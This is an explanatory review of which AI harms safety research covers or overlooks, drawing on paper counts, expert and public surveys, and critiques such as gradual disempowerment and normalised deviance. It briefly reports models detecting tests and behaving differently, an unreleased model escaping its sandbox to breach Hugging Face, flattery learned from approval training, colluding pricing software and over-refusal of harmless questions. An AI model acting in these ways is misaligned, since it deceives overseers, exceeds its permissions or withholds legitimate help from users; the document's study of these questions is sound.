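The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by 29 national governments, reviews evidence instead of setting research priorities. It groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include lost jobs and threats to human autonomy. Its discussion of autonomy covers companion chatbots and the weakening of critical thinking, two concerns that Chalkidis and Søgaard had trouble finding at AI conferences. Silva and Oduro chose a definition of safety narrower than the report's range of risks, so their count would leave out any research on jobs.

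| Harm | Paper counts | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Main topic of 1 in 2,182 safety papers | Policy area | Included |
| Scheming and loss of control | Main topic of 16 in 2,182 | Policy area | Included |
| Harm to users' mental health | At most 10 in about 18,000 papers in 2025 | Policy area | Included |
| Loss of skills | None found | Not a policy area | Included |
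| Lost jobs | Not counted separately | Not a policy area | Included |
| Discrimination | 1,778 papers, sorted as ethics | Not a policy area | In the 2025 edition only |

Loss of skills has the weakest coverage in this table. Discrimination is missing from both 2026 agendas but is one of the most studied harms.

### What a small number of papers can mean

Few papers are about catastrophic risks such as scheming and biological weapons, or everyday harms such as addiction and bad medical advice. The counts therefore give little support to the complaint that safety researchers neglect present harms because they focus on catastrophic ones. Most of these researchers write about ways to inspect, attack and train models, which could help with either kind of harm.

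A small number of papers on a risk also doesn't prove neglect, because the science is sometimes far ahead of its use. The Singapore Consensus describes research on child safety and image abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. One large company installing the existing tools might protect more children than another hundred papers on detecting abusive images.

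Other problems attract few papers because they are hard to study. Some models now detect when researchers are testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test for scheming may behave differently elsewhere. A young researcher who needs publications has good reason to choose a topic with clearer results, such as finding new ways to make a chatbot break its rules.

Researchers may also be right to ignore a subject. In 2004, British reviewers of nanotechnology discussed self-replicating machines only in an appendix, and nothing since then suggests that researchers in the field should have written more about them.

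Much of the work on biological misuse takes place inside companies. Casper and colleagues write that several developers have tested their models and can no longer rule out a high risk of such misuse. Silva and Oduro's count leaves out company reports and preprints, so the single paper they found is a poor measure of how much work is being done. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but without those details, outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good.

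Even a complete count would treat all papers alike. A trial that follows 1,000 chatbot users for a year costs far more than a new test score, but each might produce one paper. Funding and staffing figures would show more about priorities, but none of the four studies collected them.

### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and asked them which risks they considered most severe. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

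The 24 risks came from the combined list in the AI risk repository. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert who gave the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points would rate the risk at 3.45 out of 5, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

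They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Reckless competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
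| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

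These figures are alarming, but their threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would have qualified. An earlier forecasting exercise defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and its estimates of the probability that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

It would also be wrong to combine the percentages into a chance that at least one of the risks occurs, because the risks overlap and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent.

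The order of the top five risks means little, since their average scores differ by only 0.05 points. The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues. Only 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through other participants, took part. Each expert rated only risks in their own specialities, so the people rating a risk had chosen to work on it.

Every expert also picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose it. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came eighth on this measure and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything the experts cared about. They also acknowledge that its thresholds are easier to picture for an attack than for gradual social change, which puts diffuse harms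 at a disadvantage.

The way risks are grouped also affects the results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes humiliating or sexual images in its definition of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so the survey has no separate estimate for them. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the scale had no column for harm to an AI. Several experts said their ratings of AI welfare reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

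The ranking only partly matches the paper counts. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe but were the main topic of just 11 safety papers. Competition and concentration of power are largely matters for economists and political scientists, so a machine-learning conference would publish little on them. False information, by contrast, is among the most common safety subjects in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count.

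### Where experts and the public differ

The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults similar questions in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, though the two groups shared some worries.

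| Possible harm | Experts very or extremely concerned | Public very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Lost jobs | 25% | 56% |

The experts were about as worried as the public about faults in what AI systems produce, but much less worried about what AI might do to work and friendships. Similarly, in the 2007 nanotechnology survey, the public worried more than scientists about lost jobs. The difference does not show who is right. Many of the experts earn their living from AI and may have less to fear from it, while many of the public had little experience of it in 2024.

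The result also depends on which experts are surveyed. Pew found its experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences, so many of them probably build or study the technology itself. The Delphi panel's specialists in AI's risks put inequality and unemployment among the five dangers most likely to remain catastrophic even after practical precautions.

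## Arguments about which harms AI safety is prone to overlook

Paper counts and expert surveys show which harms get attention in a particular year, but not whether researchers will keep missing the others. Researchers may have neglected a harm because it is new, or because they looked at it and judged it minor. Some critics of AI safety go further and argue that the field's methods would leave out certain harms even if those harms were enormous.

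AI safety would be structurally prone to overlook a class of harm if one of the field's working rules excluded that class regardless of its size. One can check this by imagining the harm a thousand times larger and asking whether the rule would still exclude it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Any harm that grew large enough would meet this threshold. But OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if the harm is also "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A harm that built up over ten years and could still be repaired would not get this attention, however many people it affected.

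California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a similar limit. Wharton's *SB 53* calls it the first American statute focused specifically on AI safety. It requires large developers to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises this as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition would exclude deaths that a chatbot contributed to one at a time, even if there were 10,000 of them.

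A harm missing from one document may still be covered elsewhere in the field. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers less severe harms. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* could find no technical reason for this except the rule about instantaneous or irremediable harm. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. That document covers harmful manipulation, so lawmakers had in effect put the subject back.

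Critics have proposed at least five structural gaps in AI safety. Each row of the table has the premises in the first two columns and the conclusion in the third.

| What safety researchers mostly do | What is true of some harms | What researchers would therefore miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test one model at a time | They arise only when many systems and people interact | Collusion, conflict and chain reactions |
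| Test before release | They take months or years of use to appear | Loss of skills |
| Look for a malicious user or a misaligned system | They need neither | Gradual loss of human influence |
| Study models | They begin in the companies that build the models | Slowly weakening safety standards |
| Count the harm that precautions prevent | Precautions cause them | Concentrated power and withheld benefits |

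### Many systems interacting

Engineers usually check that each part of a machine works as specified, but Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every part does. They accept that a responsible AI system needs good scores on tests of fairness or safety, but such scores do not show that the system will be safe where people use it.

One example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from the cost of their past treatment. Treatment for Black patients had cost less than treatment for white patients with the same conditions, because Black patients had received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would hide it. The harm came from using cost to estimate need in a health system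 that was already unequal.

Interactions between AI systems could be even harder to foresee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination (systems with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (systems with different goals work against each other), and collusion (systems cooperate against people's interests).

Its case study of collusion concerns German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely around 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists compared places with two competing stations. When only one station adopted the software, profit margins did not change, but when both did, margins rose. An inspector who tested either station's program alone might have found nothing wrong. The economists had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and such programs are much simpler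 than today's AI agents. Even so, the study is good evidence that a group of systems can cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

AI researchers recognize that models can be dangerous in combination. *The AI risk repository* has a category for this risk and describes agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Researchers have a practical reason to start with single models, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before counting different tasks and users. But listing a risk in a database does not change what a company tests before a release, so the gap may persist in practice.

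A serious accident would support the argument if every system involved had passed its own tests and investigators traced the accident to the way the systems interacted. The argument would be much weaker if researchers could predict which models would misbehave in groups by testing each one alone.

### Harm that builds up after release

Companies have weeks or months to test a model before release, and the testers mostly judge its answers, so they can't see how two years of daily use affects a person. If people gradually lose the ability to do tasks they hand over to AI, these tests won't reveal it. Doctors in Poland who had become used to working with AI found fewer growths without it, which may be an early example of this loss.

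Earlier counts found almost no research on this subject at the main AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, which they say rest heavily on their own perceptions:

- Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers.
- They earn money when people use their products more.
- Some harms are easy to identify in a piece of text or an image.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
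- Universities tend to follow the subjects that companies choose.

Only the third reason comes close to a structural gap, because recognising dependence requires following a person through many conversations, while a tester can recognise an offensive reply just by reading it. The other four are incentives that new laws or different funding could change.

Companies can study how people use a model after release. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. They also became more frequent over time, and users rated these conversations higher.

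The study measured the potential for harm in transcripts, so it does not show how many people were harmed. But even a low rate could matter. If a service had 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 had the potential for harm, that would be 10,000 such conversations a day.

Whether losing a skill is a harm depends on what replaces it. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths alone may find more with AI, and patients benefit as long as the AI works and somebody can tell when it is wrong. Gradual release with continued monitoring, which the Singapore Consensus recommends for mental health, can catch slow harms that testing before release misses. This is a better remedy than testing each model for five years before release, because people would lose five years of its benefits and the model would be obsolete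 by the time it came out.

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by randomly assigning trainee doctors or programmers to work with or without AI for a year, then testing both groups without it. A large gap that remained after a few weeks of practice would support the argument, especially if the trainees who had used AI were also worse at noticing its mistakes. Equal scores, or a quick recovery, would count against it.

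### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI's dangers at the time, into misuse and accidents, leaves out structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that reasonable choices add up to a bad outcome. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocked timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the war, while others dispute it.

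A case closer to AI is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because frequent braking might make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

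Some companies still use the older division. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sorted AI risks into two major categories in 2025: malicious use and loss of control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed argument for a catastrophe without a culprit. In brief, it has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
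2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and also because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
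6. If the process goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and the loss could be permanent.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70 per cent. A government that depends on taxes from working citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended and the economy was booming.

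A related idea is accumulative risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual picture of one decisive disaster with many smaller harms that gradually weaken society. These might include manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived could cause a collapse. If this is right, research on everyday harms would also reduce the risk of such a collapse.

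The evidence for both arguments is still thin, since they mostly concern systems more capable than today's, and there are several good objections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from the Alignment Forum website, points out that if AI did all the work, the income would by default go to the people who owned the machines, and governments could tax the rest. Political and business leaders with truthful AI advisers would also know if they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. On this view, a small group is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The notes' rough guess is that either this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite successful alignment.

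That is one person's estimate after a couple of days' work. The objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is much less reassuring, because most people would be in the group without power. It also leaves open whether present methods would detect such a concentration of power, since it could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power.

People also disagree about what happens when everyone has a capable AI adviser. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper said the outcome depends on whether groups cooperate more or less easily as all their members become more intelligent. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The advisers may also be unequal. A reply to *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* describes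 a hypothetical citizen with an old model facing a government that runs tens of thousands of much better ones.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only developments that make the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or political influence often organise, and their resistance could slow the use of AI or reverse it. It could also turn into a serious conflict. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit et al., who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies gaining economic power would use it to weaken the opposition. But neither side shows whether the resistance would be stronger than the companies' efforts to weaken it.

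Such a loss of control would be hard to recognise while it was happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studies over many years might detect it before the worst effects. A falling share of income from work would not be enough evidence, because people might receive the money in other ways. Stronger evidence would be a government that became less responsive to its voters as it relied more on AI, and stayed that way despite repeated attempts at reform. The failed reforms matter because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and no realistic way to regain it. The argument would be seriously weakened if AI did most of the work in some country while elections still changed its policies and ordinary people shared the income.

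### Drift inside AI companies

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers argued against launching because cold weather might make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and each made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require dishonesty, since the people who approved the launch thought it was safe.

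Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same kind of drift, and that researchers who study only the models will not see it. They describe four causes:

- **Production pressure:** deadlines and rivals make caution expensive, so people have to prove that a product is dangerous instead of proving that it is safe.
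- **False assurance:** staff treat the absence of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** people in one department know about a danger, but the information never reaches those who could act on it.
- **Weaker independent oversight:** inspectors come to rely on the company they inspect.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives this argument some support. During testing, an unreleased model escaped from its restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

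This might be false assurance or an ordinary forecasting mistake. To show drift, investigators would need evidence that staff had seen smaller warning signs and grown used to them. OpenAI's response in August looks more like a correction than drift. It paused about two weeks of training, began rewriting its framework, and required continuous monitoring of its most capable models during training that rewards successful behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was by then under growing scrutiny, so outside pressure may have helped.

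Barkett and colleagues studied *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar behaviour in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies drift too, but if nearly every organisation drifts, nobody can predict from drift alone which ones will fail.

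Another difficulty is that the people involved often already know about the danger. Kroll and colleagues say this was true of several famous disasters. Where people already knew, the failure lies with managers who did not act, and a longer list of risks would not have helped.

Outside inspection is the best answer to the charge that nobody is looking. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and an opportunity for the assessors to talk to employees. The arrangement is promising, though OpenAI invited the assessors and could presumably choose not to renew the pilot.

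To test the argument, the assessors could count how often managers waive the company's own safety rules and check whether waivers become more common with each release. They could also check whether staff objections ever delay anything. Routine waivers without new evidence of safety would be a bad sign. If the company tightened its rules after each near miss, that would be strong evidence against drift.

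### Safety measures that do harm

People who design a precaution tend to focus on the harm it is meant to prevent, but precautions can also do harm. The Fukushima evacuation, for example, killed some of the people it was meant to protect. If AI safety researchers record only the benefits of their proposals, they will recommend some that do more harm than good.

Withheld benefits are the easiest of these harms to measure. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published a test containing 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model refused outright to answer 38 per cent of them. Such a refusal is usually only a nuisance, but it could be serious for someone asking about a drug overdose or trying to fix a weakness in a hospital's software.

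Safety methods can also have unexpected effects. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Companies later used such methods to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, but a model trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them. An ineffective precaution can cause harm by persuading people to take more risks. Kroll and colleagues criticise audits and documentation that companies carry out as rituals without asking how they make anyone safer.

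The most serious worry is that safety policy could concentrate power. If only a few companies could afford government-required tests, they might face less competition. If officials judged the best models too dangerous for the public, a small group would have abilities that nobody else had. Letting anyone download a model is also dangerous, because its makers can then no longer stop criminals from using it.

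California's legislators tried to limit the burden on smaller companies by applying most of the bill's duties only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Objections to the burden of the safety rules also led legislators to drop a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

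Companies lose customers when a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, so they have a strong incentive to notice. This is a good reason to doubt that the field of AI safety is structurally prone to overlook the costs of caution. The argument that it is prone to do so is more convincing where the people harmed have little commercial influence, as with speakers of African American English whose harmless posts a language filter removes. It is also more convincing where a company would gain from the harm. For example, a large developer has little reason to complain about a rule that keeps out its rivals.

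To test the worry that strict rules concentrate power, economists could compare similar markets with and without them. The worry would gain support if the number of serious competitors fell faster where the rules applied. To assess refusals, researchers could compare the harm a filter prevents with the legitimate work it blocks. Researchers who published only the harm prevented would be making the mistake the critics describe, because they would leave out the harm the filter causes.

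### Ranking by severity is a choice

Many safety researchers would reply that they know about these harms and have deliberately put others first. OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Such a decision isn't an oversight, but people can disagree with it, often because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the lives of future people count.

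An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that AI will make life slightly worse for 2 billion people, each of whom loses the equivalent of 1 per cent of a life. The expected loss is

0.95 × 2 billion × 0.01 = 19 million lives.

Suppose there is also a small chance, *p*, of human extinction. This would kill 8 billion people and prevent the births of 100 billion more, which is roughly 750 years of births at the present rate. If each future person counts for a fraction *w* of a living one, the expected loss is

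*p* × (8 billion + *w* × 100 billion).

| Chance of extinction | Future people count for nothing | Each counts for a tenth of a living person | Each counts the same as a living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 million | 1.8 million | 10.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 18 million | 108 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 180 million | 1,080 million |

If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the diffuse harm is worse in every column, and if it is 1 in 100, extinction is worse in every column. At 1 in 1,000, the answer depends on how much future people count. Someone who ignores them should worry more about extinction only if its probability is above about 1 in 420. For someone who counts them equally with people alive today, the threshold is about 1 in 5,700, or about 1 in 530,000 if there could be 10 trillion future people instead of 100 billion. Nobody can measure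 a probability that small, so if the future population could be large enough, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the moral assumption about how much future people count.

The choice of what to work on also depends on how much of each risk can be removed. Suppose the same money could remove a tenth of the diffuse harm or a thousandth of the extinction risk. Even in the bottom right cell of the table, where extinction looks over 50 times worse, the money would save 1.9 million lives if spent on the diffuse harm and 1.08 million if spent on extinction. These fractions are also invented, but a researcher choosing between the two problems has to guess at them.

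Ranking by severity is therefore a reasonable defence if researchers have made such a comparison, but not if they left the harm out because it was slow or had no single cause. A rule that counts only single incidents would exclude the diffuse harm in this example, whichever column of the table a person preferred.

### Known risks, recovery and the endless list

The field also already covers much of what the critics say it overlooks. Grey and Segerie wrote their survey as a chapter of an introductory AI safety textbook, and it has sections on accumulative risks, concentration of power, mass unemployment and enfeeblement, their term for people becoming too dependent on AI. Critics can still object that these subjects appear more in textbooks and lists than in the tests companies use to decide whether to release a model.

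Another defence is that people may not get a second chance with advanced AI. Societies eventually banned asbestos and CFCs, far too late for many victims, but other people survived to learn from the mistake. As Grey and Segerie explain, nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity or permanently took away its future. This justifies more attention to extinction than the history of earlier technologies would suggest. But it applies to any permanent harm, including a slow one, so it doesn't justify leaving out gradual disempowerment. The notes critical of the gradual disempowerment argument give a better reason to postpone work on it, which is that people will understand a slow problem better, and can respond more effectively, once it begins. That is true only if they notice it while they still have the power to act.

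Some critics also have a rule that excludes certain harms regardless of their size. Kroll and colleagues decline to consider risks from hypothetical future inventions because they think such scenarios distract from how real systems cause harm. Whatever its merits, this rule would exclude even a catastrophe from a future AI system.

Anyone can name another neglected risk. Researchers have catalogued more than 1,600 descriptions of AI risks, and one person who spent a week on each would need about 31 years. Critics can also list the same problem under several names. For example, a person gradually handing over decisions to a flattering chatbot could be classed as slow harm, harm without a culprit, or harm from interaction. A new entry deserves attention when its proposer can identify the rule that excludes it from assessments, give at least one real case that the rule missed, and say what evidence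 would show that the worry was mistaken.
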